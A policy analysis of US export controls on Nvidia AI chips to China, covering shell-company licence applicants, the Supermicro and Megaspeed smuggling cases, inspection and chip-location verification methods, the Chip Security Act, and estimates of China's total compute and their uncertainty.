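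New Matrix was 17 months old, and the building's directory did not list it. *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」* (彭, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the investigation, adds that the property managers had no record of the company. New Matrix's owner had links to a private equity fund that Washington blacklisted in 2024. Two analysts suspected that companies connected with the fund had set up New Matrix as a front. Nobody has proved this, and an empty registered office does not prove it, because a company can operate elsewhere.

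The problem may involve more than one company. According to J News Network, the House committee said that New Matrix, Maginfra and Aivres Systems appeared in several Nvidia applications and that public reports had linked them to a risk of diversion. The committee's claim that they may be smuggling fronts is only an accusation. But an average approval covered about 42,000 chips, so a single false entry could leave BIS with the wrong location for more compute than all the A800s that China bought.

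BIS's failure to notice an empty building is more likely due to haste than to a shortage of staff. It approved only 21 of these applications in five months, and much of the evidence against New Matrix came from Chinese company records and a visit to a business park. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that Kessler pressed staff to speed up approvals. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Kessler sometimes did so over other agencies' objections. The Commerce Department responded that the January rule imposes significant extra security requirements on applicants.

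The New Matrix case also offers some support for licensing. The company's role was on record with BIS, so officials had a name and address they could have checked before any chips moved, which they don't get when a smuggler uses a front company. But a name on a licence is useful only if someone follows it up, and here journalists seem to have done so before the government did.

### How an end-use check works

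BIS can visit a buyer before granting a licence, to check whether the company is real, or after delivery, to check whether the goods are where they should be. Avellar and Grunewald set out how a visit to a data centre should go. The company sends its licence, a floor plan and a list of serial numbers. Inspectors then pick chips at random, compare their serial numbers with the list, photograph them and write a report.

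They don't need to examine many chips. If some are missing and the inspectors choose from the full list at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(number of chips checked)

If a tenth of a buyer's chips are missing, inspectors who check 30 have a 96 per cent chance of discovering that some are gone. If only one in a hundred is missing, they would need to check about 300 for a similar chance. They could reasonably do that in a day, even for a buyer with 75,000 H200s, if the chips are in one place.

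The calculation works only if inspectors have an accurate list and the chips they see are real. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS's records show how many chips a buyer has received over time, not how many should be at each site. Sellers and buyers can also stage a site for inspection. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say the defendants filled a site with dummy servers carrying copied serial-number stickers after the real servers had gone to China, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors therefore need to switch machines on as well as read their labels.

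Access is the bigger difficulty in China. Under a 2004 understanding between the two governments, American officials ask China's Ministry of Commerce to arrange each visit, and Chinese officials come along. Surprise inspections are therefore impossible, and the ministry can delay a visit until it is no longer useful.

Washington has some leverage over whether Beijing allows these checks, but only while Chinese companies want American goods. In October 2022 BIS announced that if a foreign government blocked a check for 60 days, it would put the company on its Unverified List, which makes American goods harder to buy. After another 60 days it could move the company to the Entity List. That December BIS removed about two dozen Chinese organisations from the Unverified List because Beijing had allowed the checks. This is some of the best evidence that export controls can produce information Washington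 could not otherwise get, since without goods to withhold, it would have had little to offer Beijing in return.

BIS also had only six officers for the region in 2025, and they had to cover every controlled product, not only AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald describe the bureau's budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated, and they do not expect the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for fiscal year 2027 to close the gap. They propose letting accredited private auditors do some of the checking.

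Another of their proposals would avoid site visits. BIS would choose a serial number at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to the nearest American embassy or consulate. An owner whose chips had gone to another country would struggle to meet the deadline. Data centres already replace faulty chips, so the cost would be low. The proposal suits Malaysia or Singapore better than China, because Beijing could forbid companies to comply. Proof that a chip licensed for China is still there also does not show who is using it.

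### The supercomputer precedent

The United States has tried to check computers in China on a large scale before. In the 1990s it allowed American companies to sell fairly powerful computers there, and Congress worried that some would end up in weapons laboratories. So the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998 required the Commerce Department to check, after delivery, every computer above a set speed sold to China and certain other countries.

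That was a much stricter duty than anything in the H200 rule, which leaves BIS to decide what to confirm and how. It was also easier to meet, because a supercomputer was a single large machine at a known address, while a buyer can split 75,000 H200s among dozens of sites.

The record of such checks is discouraging. Congress's audit office, the GAO, reviewed them in 2004 in *Post-Shipment Verification Provides Limited Assurance That Dual-Use Items Are Being Properly Used*. From 2000 to 2002 the Commerce Department checked about 6 per cent of the licences it approved for countries of concern, for goods of all kinds. The GAO singled out China for limiting access to the places where the goods were. It also found that American officials often didn't check whether buyers were obeying the licence conditions, and often lacked the technical training to do so.

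The last finding matters most for AI chips. An inspector can confirm that a machine is in the right room, but many of the H200 conditions concern who uses the chips over a network. To check those conditions, BIS would need the buyer's usage records and a way to confirm they were complete. Alibaba would be reluctant to hand over its customers' records, and Chinese law might well forbid it.

Visits also tend to confirm only what a buyer has declared, so BIS could verify every licensed H200 in China without learning anything about smuggled B200s in the next building. Avellar and Grunewald cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors concentrated on specific facilities in Iraq and missed a secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency later began using a much wider range of information about each country.

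### Does monitoring drive buyers away?

Tang and Tran doubt whether anyone can audit the H200 conditions inside China. Besides redirected chips and shell companies, they cite China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which encourages companies and the armed forces to share technology and so makes it hard to say what counts as a civilian user. An exporter could honestly certify that its chips were for a commercial cloud company and still not know whether the army was among the company's customers.

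Intelligence agencies may now be better placed than anyone else to make license conditions credible on questions such as whether a particular company is a front for the military. But Phillips-Robins and Tan doubt that these agencies are suited to counting commercial chips, and a secret source inside one Chinese company would not reveal much about the others.

Tang and Tran's more serious objection is that each new condition gives Beijing another reason to avoid American chips, which would shrink the market that licensing is supposed to reveal. Beijing requires some importers to buy Chinese chips too, reportedly in a ratio of 70 to 30. If the 70 refers to Chinese chips, a company that wants 75,000 H200s has to buy 175,000 Chinese chips. BIS would have a detailed application for the H200s but no record of the Chinese chips.

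So far the evidence fits industrial policy better than fear of disclosure, though the disclosure argument is plausible. Beijing was reportedly more willing to allow H200s for training than for inference. This would help protect Huawei's sales, because Chinese chips handle inference better than training. Fear of disclosure would not explain the difference, since the American disclosure rules are the same for both uses. Beijing also discouraged purchases of the H20, even though its buyers did not face the H200 rule's long list of certifications.

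Chinese companies may still prefer products that require less disclosure. One possible example is the reported order for more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, which apparently need no licence, though price and availability could explain the order equally well. Either way, BIS will not receive a list of remote users for those cards.

The release of the licence records could make buyers more cautious too. The House committee drew attention to Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD because the Pentagon lists them as Chinese military companies. AsiaOne quotes Chris McGuire calling it "astonishing" that they accounted for more than 30 per cent of the chips. He spoke of chips "sent to China", but he was describing approvals. Chinese supercomputer owners avoided publicity after the sanctions on Sugon. A Chinese cloud company that names its customers in an H200 application now has a similar reason to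 be cautious, because Congress might publish the list.

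## What do investigations and chip tracking reveal?

Investigations can uncover information that buyers would not disclose in a licence application. Investigators usually arrive after the chips have gone, so enforcement tends to expose more smuggling than it stops. Epoch AI notes that one arrest can also reveal a repeat offender's earlier shipments.

A simple model shows how large the difference can be. Suppose each smuggler plans 20 shipments, customs officers have a 5 per cent chance of catching each one, and a single catch ends the operation and opens its books. The chance that the officers catch a given smuggler at some point is:

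1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

Officers stop only one in 20 attempted smuggling shipments, but about 41 per cent of those that get through are later discovered. Real smugglers keep worse records than assumed here, so the true share discovered later is probably lower.

### The Supermicro case

The largest known case shows that an investigation can expose a lot about chip smuggling, but only months later. In *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (19 March 2026), the Department of Justice alleges that a front company claiming to be the end user ordered $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million of them went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Based on Epoch AI's figure of about 80,000 chips for the whole $2.5 billion, that is roughly 16,000 chips in three weeks.

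| Event | Time since the mid-May 2025 shipments |
| --- | --- |
| The server maker audits the buyer's warehouse | 3 months |
| A Commerce Department officer inspects the stored servers | 7 months |
| Prosecutors unseal the indictment | 10 months |
| One defendant pleads guilty | 17 months |

The delay was longer for the earliest shipments. According to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), the scheme began around October 2023, almost two and a half years before the public heard of it.

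The defendants allegedly staged their dummy servers for the server maker's compliance staff, then reused some of them for the Commerce Department's inspection. The Justice Department describes only an "attempt to pass" the government inspection, so the officer may not have believed the servers were real. FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) reasonably blames weak company checks, but a government inspector who only counted boxes could have made the same mistake. A visit that fools the inspector is worse than no visit, because it leaves a false record that the chips are where they should be. In this case, surveillance cameras filmed the preparations, which provided evidence of the deception.

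The evidence is stronger now than when Epoch AI used it in April. Ting-Wei Sun, described in the indictment as a broker and "fixer", pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to smuggle goods and obstruct justice. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges. Sun's plea makes it hard to doubt that a scheme existed, but it doesn't confirm how much of the $2.5 billion reached China.

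Investigators also know more than the public does. The Justice Department says the defendants' messages discussed how many servers to order and where in China to send them. If the sales had been legal, the US government would not normally have known those destinations, and could not have learned them from company accounts or satellite images. This is probably the best example of the controls producing information about where chips are, though it covers only the people whose messages investigators obtained.

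The case also shows how little officials seem to have known while the chips were moving. In mid-2025, US officials thought only about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*, which retells a Bloomberg report. People familiar with the investigations doubted that any network could smuggle more than 100,000. According to the later allegations, one front company was already buying chips on nearly that scale, and a number equal to about two-thirds of the officials' estimate had gone to China in three weeks that spring. The officials may have been counting only confirmed chips, but the gap is still very wide.

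### Following Megaspeed through customs records

Investigators learned about the Supermicro scheme from people and documents inside it. Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, came under suspicion partly because it imported more chips than its data centres appeared to hold. According to Thairath Online, customs records from Malaysia and Indonesia show that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's staff visited its sites and found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips, which left about 50,000 unaccounted for.

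US officials had noticed the mismatch between imports and data-centre capacity, Tom's Hardware reports. Electricity gives a rough version of the same check:

power needed = number of chips × power per chip

If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, as an H100 does, 136,000 chips would need about 190 megawatts. Megaspeed had 68.4 megawatts at one Malaysian site, enough for about 49,000 chips. The rest could be at its other sites, but an analyst can add up the capacity of every known site and see how many chips exceed what those sites could power.

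The published numbers aren't quite consistent. More than half of the imported chips were Blackwell models, so fewer than 68,000 were older ones. But Crypto News Navigator reports that Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips. If so, about 80,000 of the 86,000 chips they found must have been older models, which is more than the customs records show Megaspeed importing. The two counts may come from different visits, or Megaspeed may have got older chips by routes that the customs records don't cover. In the second case, more than 50,000 chips would be missing.

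In late 2024, a year before these figures came out, BIS inspectors visited Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre and found Nvidia servers still in their crates, according to Tom's Hardware. Cloud companies usually install expensive chips as fast as they can, so officials suspected that these would be sent elsewhere. Megaspeed still received another batch of Blackwell chips in November 2025.

Customs records therefore exposed this flow while it was still going on, much sooner than the Supermicro indictment did. But they don't show where the chips went after leaving the port. Nvidia's later claim to have found nearly all of Megaspeed's chips is disputed, and two years after the BIS inspection the public still can't tell how many, if any, went on to China.

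The investigation may have made the remaining chips harder to follow. *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the Malaysian operator ended Megaspeed's contract after the US inquiry began and gave Megaspeed's 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another company. Any Megaspeed chips at that site would have had to move, so inspectors could no longer find them at the address they knew.

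### What tenders, invoices and company registers add

Megaspeed was large enough to stand out in national trade data. C4ADS (2026) combines Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to study smaller flows.

Chinese public institutions publish details of their purchases. C4ADS found that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts and were supplied by companies without the usual credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. These purchase records show the final owner, which customs data and most indictments don't, but 56 chips are too few to matter to any estimate of China's total.

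The 50 diverted shipments C4ADS identified were worth $13.4 million, or about $268,000 each, which is roughly what the universities paid for one eight-chip server. At that price, the shipments would contain about 450 chips in total, or one for every thousand in Epoch AI's central estimate of the number smuggled. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly, so it will have missed others. It also used company registers to trace Megaspeed's ultimate owners, who it says may have ties to China. Tracing owners could show who benefits from a shipment, but it doesn't show where the chips are.

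Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*, which draws on Bloomberg, describes invoices from a set of Chinese tax records. They show that Sharetronic, a Chinese company that sells and rents AI servers, sold about 300 servers with restricted chips to a Shenzhen subsidiary for $92 million. At eight chips each, the servers would hold about 2,400 chips, more than 40 times as many as C4ADS found in university purchases. The invoices don't show how the servers got into China, but they suggest that some owners of smuggled chips keep ordinary accounts, presumably because Chinese law doesn't prohibit the trade.

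### Finding a chip by timing its replies

Researchers and prosecutors have to reconstruct a chip's journey from whatever documents they can find. Location verification would instead use evidence from the chip itself. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a short message and times the reply. The chip signs its reply with a unique secret key, so another chip can't easily reply in its place.

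No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is close. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back:

greatest possible distance = reply time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

Suppose an exporter declares that a chip is in Johor, and the landmark is across the strait in Singapore. The nearest part of mainland China is about 2,000 kilometres away, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 20 milliseconds.

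| Reply time | Greatest possible distance | What an inspector can conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 milliseconds | 200 km | The chip is in or near southern Malaysia |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | The chip is not in China |
| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | The chip could be in Johor or in southern China |
| No reply | Unknown | The chip could be anywhere, including in a box |

A cautious inspector would use the speed of light in empty space, 300,000 kilometres per second, in case part of the route is faster than fibre. A reply in 10 milliseconds would then mean the chip is within 1,500 kilometres, which still rules out China.

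The test can confirm that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is far away, because a busy network or a roundabout route can also slow a reply. It is also less useful near a border. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to show that a chip had not crossed the border, and ordinary network equipment can easily add more delay than that. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a dense network of landmarks near the places with the highest risk of diversion.

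Developing the chip software is estimated to cost less than $1 million, and running the landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Engineers have tested a basic version on the H100. But a chip can respond only once it has been installed and connected to a network, so the method wouldn't detect diversion in transit. The servers that inspectors found in crates at Megaspeed would not have responded, whether or not their owner was honest.

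Determined owners can also interfere with the timing, and someone who took control of a landmark could falsify its results. CSET's September 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips* therefore recommends that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the landmarks. It concludes that timing checks, backed by physical inspections, are the most feasible way to verify location and would generate leads and raise smugglers' costs. But it warns that the method has "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention.

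### Which methods answer which question?

Avellar and Grunewald compared ten methods they think the United States could put in place within about a year. The ratings in the table are their own judgements.

| Method | What it checks | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Export documents | Location | Low | Low |
| On-site inspections | Location | High | High |
| Fixed video cameras | Location | Medium | Moderate, for setup only |
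| Video tours directed by an auditor | Location | Medium | Moderate |
| Random requests to send in a chip | Location | High | Moderate |
| Timing of replies | Location | High | Low |
| Stricter KYC checks | User | Medium | Low |
| Audits of those KYC checks | User | Medium | Low |
| Comparing declared use with the buyer's business | Use | Low | Low |
| Audits of the capacity that cloud companies supply | Use | Medium | Moderate |

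The three methods rated high all check where a chip is, and none of the methods that check who uses it, or for what, is rated above medium. A chip that ByteDance rents in Johor would pass a location test because it is where its owner said it would be. Chip tracking would therefore reveal most about smuggling and very little about remote access, which ChinaTalk considers the larger channel.

CSET disagrees with part of this ranking. Avellar and Grunewald also rate asking owners to mail in chips as highly effective, but CSET considers timing checks more robust. Both reports favour combining methods, using timing checks to find suspicious cases and inspectors to follow them up.

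Combining chip tracking with inspections could also give BIS a known population to sample at random, which enforcement lacks. Suppose BIS has a register of 100,000 chips in one country and 3,000 of them don't respond. Inspectors pick 100 of the 3,000 at random and find that 40 are missing. They could then estimate that about 1,200 chips are missing, or 1.2 per cent of the register, without guessing what share of smuggling investigators usually detect. They could also inspect some of the chips that did respond, to see how often owners cheat.

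Some chips would go silent for innocent reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year because of faults. At that rate, about 4,500 chips in a register of a million would fail each year, so BIS would need accurate reports of repairs before it could treat a silent chip as suspicious.

### Nvidia's own software

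Nvidia already sells the hardware this would require and has begun to build the software. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed that the tool could show which country a chip was in but wouldn't say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

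Nvidia's tracking software was optional at first, which limited its value for enforcement because smugglers would decline to use it. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to adopt the software, which can track chips for US government audits (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The requirement covers companies like Megaspeed, which was a neocloud. But it depends on Nvidia's willingness to cut off a paying customer, and a chip resold several times may never reach anyone who has agreed to install the software.

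The industry has given different answers about whether mandatory tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports them, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to MIT Technology Review's request to confirm his account. The H100 test and Nvidia's own product make Foster's account more believable, at least for identifying which country a chip is in. It is harder to build tracking that can withstand a well-funded attempt to cheat.

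### What the Chip Security Act would cover

Those requirements come from the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025 and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026. In July, lawmakers moved to add three China-related export-control measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Faisal says Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed. The act had not become law as of early December, but it probably will, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

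The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on every covered AI chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). If the president signs the bill around the new year, the requirement might not begin until about the end of 2027.

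How much Washington would learn depends on which mechanism the department chose. The options include timing checks, inspections and company statements. Company statements would add little to what licence applications already contain, and the New Matrix case shows how wrong those can be. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that the text calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, so owners would have time to prepare. Foster wants to go further next year with a bill that would require an advanced chip to have a valid licence before it could connect.

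Because the duty applies when chips are exported or change hands abroad, it wouldn't cover most of the Nvidia chips already in China. Manufacturers could in principle add location checks to older chips with a software update, since the secret keys are already in the hardware. But owners would have to install the update, and those with smuggled chips have good reason not to. The hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers had moved by the end of 2025 would stay as hard to count as they are now, until they wore out or became too slow to matter. The scheme also wouldn't cover Huawei's chips.

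The committee's text seems to cover any H200s that BIS licenses for export to China in future, and a timing check would show whether they had stayed near their declared site. But Beijing could refuse to let its companies run American tracking software, or allow the chips only on isolated networks. BIS would then have to decide whether to stop the sales or allow them without the location data.

### How enforcement evidence misleads

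Until such a register exists, indictments and leaked records remain the main evidence on smuggling, but the cases they reveal are not a random sample. In the model at the start of this section, a smuggler who makes one shipment has a 95 per cent chance of going undetected, while one who makes 20 has a 36 per cent chance. Known cases will therefore overrepresent repeat offenders. They will also overrepresent schemes that involved an American company, because prosecutors can reach its staff and files, and routes through countries that make detailed customs data available. Other countries may have few known cases only because their trade records are unavailable.

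The delay also distorts the trend. If ten months is a typical gap between a shipment and a public charge, most of the smuggling from 2026 would not yet have led to an indictment by December. Few indictments that year could mean that the arrests have deterred smugglers, as Epoch AI thinks possible, or that the cases aren't ready. A comparison of 2026 with 2024 would be unreliable today because the 2026 record is less complete.

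Publishing a case can also make the next one harder to find. Inspectors can learn from the Supermicro indictment to check that a server works, but smugglers can also learn which tricks failed. After SemiAnalysis exposed a suspected trade in memory chips through two distributors, the distributors' revenues returned to normal and analysts lost one of their best indicators. Chinese universities that read the C4ADS report could leave the chip model out of their next tender, and Beijing could restrict access to the invoices that exposed Sharetronic. Investigators can protect their sources by not publishing cases, but outside estimates of smuggling will then be based on fewer cases than the government knows about.

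## How uncertain is the total, and how much of that comes from the controls?

ChinaTalk estimates a total of 2.8 million H100e across its four channels, with a 90% interval of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. That range is 9 to 24 per cent of the roughly 20 million H100e that leading designers have sold worldwide.

| Channel | Median (H100e) | 90% interval | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
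| Legal purchases | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1.4 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 2.0 |
| Rented chips | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 3.0 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 7.0 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 2.7 |

ChinaTalk seems to have calculated the interval for the total by adding up the four channels' lower limits and, separately, their upper limits, as it did for the two years of smuggling, so the interval is probably too wide. If the errors in the four channels are unrelated, it narrows to about 2.2 million to 4.0 million.

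A later ChinaTalk article, *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, gives the result as "roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million". That range covers only the central estimates, and the total's margin of error is ten times as wide.

### Which channels cause the spread?

When unrelated errors add up, their squares add:

(width of the total)² = (width of channel 1)² + (width of channel 2)² + ...

The interval for rented chips is 1.2 million H100e wide, and 1.2 squared is 1.44. The squared widths for all four channels add up to 3.09, so renting accounts for about 47 per cent of the spread. The last two columns repeat the calculation separately for the parts of each interval below and above the median.

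| Channel | Width (H100e) | Share of the spread | Below the median | Above the median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rented chips | 1,200,000 | 47% | 49% | 41% |
| Smuggled chips | 1,152,000 | 43% | 18% | 55% |
| Chinese-made chips | 540,000 | 9% | 32% | 3% |
| Legal purchases | 175,000 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The intervals are asymmetric, but the simple shares treat them as symmetric. If China has much more compute than ChinaTalk estimates, the most likely reason is undetected smuggling. If it has much less, smuggling probably explains little of the error. More likely, Chinese firms rent fewer chips than analysts assume, or Huawei's chips provide less compute.

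The errors are also somewhat related. Megaspeed's missing chips count as smuggled if they went to China, but as rented if they stayed in Malaysia and a Chinese firm rents them. An analyst who puts them in the wrong channel overcounts one channel and undercounts the other, and the two errors cancel in the total.

The shares also depend on whose estimates are used. If Epoch AI's interval for smuggling replaced ChinaTalk's, smuggling would account for 49 per cent of the spread and renting for 41 per cent. With either interval, the two channels together account for about nine tenths of the spread.

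Newer evidence suggests that the smuggling figure is now too low. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At 1.4 kilowatts each, that would be about 1.07 million H100s, more than twice ChinaTalk's median, and Blackwell chips would provide more compute for the same power. ChinaTalk made its count eight months earlier, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict.

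Part of their evidence is a gap in trade data like the one Epoch AI found. They also check prices, which helps because the customs code covers ordinary servers too. Servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. They estimate that these shipments are worth about $11 billion or more in 2026. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, $11 billion would buy about 620,000 H100e, roughly Epoch AI's central estimate for the two previous years combined. The average price is good evidence that many of these are AI servers, but not that every shipment was illegal.

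Some lawmakers have moved away from using the total. According to ChinaTalk, John Moolenaar's SCALE Act would replace his proposed 10-to-1 ratio with a rule allowing exports of chips up to 110 per cent as fast as the best that China can make at scale. Measuring the speed of a Huawei chip is much easier than counting China's chips.

### Counting workloads instead of chips

ChinaTalk's second estimate starts from what Chinese AI companies and their users do with chips. ChinaTalk first estimates that answering users' requests and other inference work keeps 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. It then works out how many chips China needs:

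chips for inference = 237,000 ÷ 55% in use at any moment ≈ 431,000 H100e

chips for training = 298 million H100e-hours a year ÷ 2,336 working hours per chip ≈ 128,000 H100e

all chips = 558,000 ÷ 20% of the whole fleet in use ≈ 2.8 million H100e

Some inputs are based on published data. For training, ChinaTalk starts with the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model and multiplies them by 1.5 because it suspects Chinese laboratories of understating their compute. It then assumes several large training runs a year at each of five big companies, and adds smaller developers and research. For business customers, the largest inference category at 50,000 H100e, it starts with OpenAI's figures on its own customers and guesses that Chinese demand is 40 per cent of American demand. ChinaTalk is least confident in its figure of 45,000 for surveillance, military and industrial uses.

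The total depends most on the last step, which assumes what share of the fleet is in use. The total is 1.9 million H100e if that share is 30 per cent and 5.6 million if it is only 10 per cent. ChinaTalk based its figure of 20 per cent on conversations and the range that others commonly propose.

The calculation also seems to count some idle time twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20 per cent as the share of all chips working at a given moment, but the 558,000 H100e already include chips that are idle between requests or training runs. Spread over a year, the training work would keep only about 34,000 H100e busy, so the number working at any moment is 271,000. Dividing that by 20 per cent gives 1.4 million, which is half of ChinaTalk's result and below its supply-side interval.

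A single utilization rate may not suit the whole fleet. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) reports that China is short of advanced computing capacity while some of its weaker chips sit underused because of incompatible software and poor scheduling. The average rate therefore depends on the mix of chips, which the estimate should itself help establish.

The two estimates' agreement at 2.8 million is weak evidence, even though their authors worked separately. If both ranges are well-calibrated 90% intervals around the same true value, the central figures should land within 5% of each other only about one time in eleven. The match is therefore mostly luck, and the demand-side author allows that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. The two methods do make extreme totals such as 300,000 or 20 million H100e unlikely. ChinaTalk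 claims little more than that, saying it is confident of its number within an order of magnitude.

### What would be uncertain without the controls?

To estimate how much of the uncertainty comes from the controls, an analyst has to imagine how China would have got the same compute without them. Most smuggling would disappear, some renting and Huawei's production would remain, and legal purchases would be much larger.

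The two readings below hold the total at ChinaTalk's figure and change only how China obtained it.

| | High reading of the controls' share | Low reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smuggling without controls | None | A fifth remains, to evade Beijing's own import limits |
| Renting | A quarter remains | Three-quarters remain |
| Chinese-made chips | Same number, with half the uncertainty, because Huawei orders openly from TSMC | Same number and uncertainty |
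| Legal purchases | Absorb the rest, counted as precisely as today | Absorb the rest, with an error of a third either way |
| Width of the combined interval, now 1.76 million H100e | 750,000 | 1.29 million |
| Share of the width due to the controls | 57% | 26% |

On these assumptions, the controls cause between a quarter and somewhat more than half of public analysts' uncertainty about the total, though the share could be lower or higher. These analysts can't see the licence applications and case files that the controls gave the US government.

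The result depends most on how accurately analysts could count a large legal market. If their count could be off by a third either way, the high reading falls from 57 per cent to 32. The error could be that large because, without the controls, analysts would not have had the China-only models that make today's count so precise. But it may be smaller, because Nvidia now reports revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters. About 40 per cent seems a fair guess for the controls' share of the uncertainty, though anyone who trusts sales records more could reasonably say half.

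Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from how Chinese companies do business and would exist without export controls. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) find in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. They point out that the biggest tenant files no annual report with US regulators, that several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange, and that most of the sources are in Chinese.

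It is harder to say how much of the uncertainty created by Beijing's choices comes from the controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes China as trying to forgo American chips to become self-reliant. If Beijing would have done this without the controls, the low reading is closer to the truth, because firms would have bought Huawei's chips even with Nvidia's on sale. If the controls persuaded Beijing to do it, Washington is also responsible for part of the uncertainty about Huawei's output. Most of the chips in ChinaTalk's count date from before August 2025, when Beijing replaced Washington as the main obstacle to legal sales, so Beijing deserves more of the blame for whatever has been hard to count in 2026.

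Holding the total fixed also hides the fact that China would probably have far more compute without controls. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute made in 2026 as China if China received no American chips, even by smuggling. Unrestricted sales of the H200 would cut that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. On those figures, China's new compute would at least triple if America's stayed the same.

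If China's total without the controls were twice as large, with the same percentage errors, the interval would be 1.5 million H100e wide in the high reading and 2.6 million in the low one, compared with 1.76 million today. In the low reading, the controls would have made the percentage error larger but the number of unaccounted-for chips smaller. Officials judging how far ahead the United States is should care more about the percentage, while inspectors looking for hidden training sites would care more about the number of chips.

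Renting and smuggling cause most of the uncertainty today, but under strict enforcement the biggest unknown would be Huawei's factories. In one Rhodium Group scenario, Washington allows Chinese firms to rent chips through large American cloud companies, and the United States has 3 to 5 times as much compute as China in 2030, depending on how well Chinese chipmakers do. In another, Washington strictly enforces its rules against renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, and the 2030 ratio ranges from 5 to 17. Because these are forecasts, the ranges include uncertainty about how much China will build as well as how well outsiders can count it.

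### How many chips does DeepSeek have?

Outsiders may know little about a single company's compute, which national totals don't show. DeepSeek has published more technical detail than most AI developers, and the United States has been investigating its chips since at least 2025, yet estimates of its compute still conflict. Some only seem to conflict because they measure different things: the compute used for one training run or all the compute the company has.

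| Source | What the claim concerns | Chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek, December 2024 | One training run (V3) | 2,048 H800s |
| Alexandr Wang, early 2025 | Total holdings | 50,000 H100s |
| SemiAnalysis, early 2025 | Total holdings, shared with its parent fund | About 50,000 of the Hopper generation |
| US official, June 2025 | Total holdings | "Large volumes" of H100s |
| US official, February 2026 | One training run (its newest model) | Blackwells, number not given |
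| Unemployment Labs, November 2026 | One training run (V4-Pro) | 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells |

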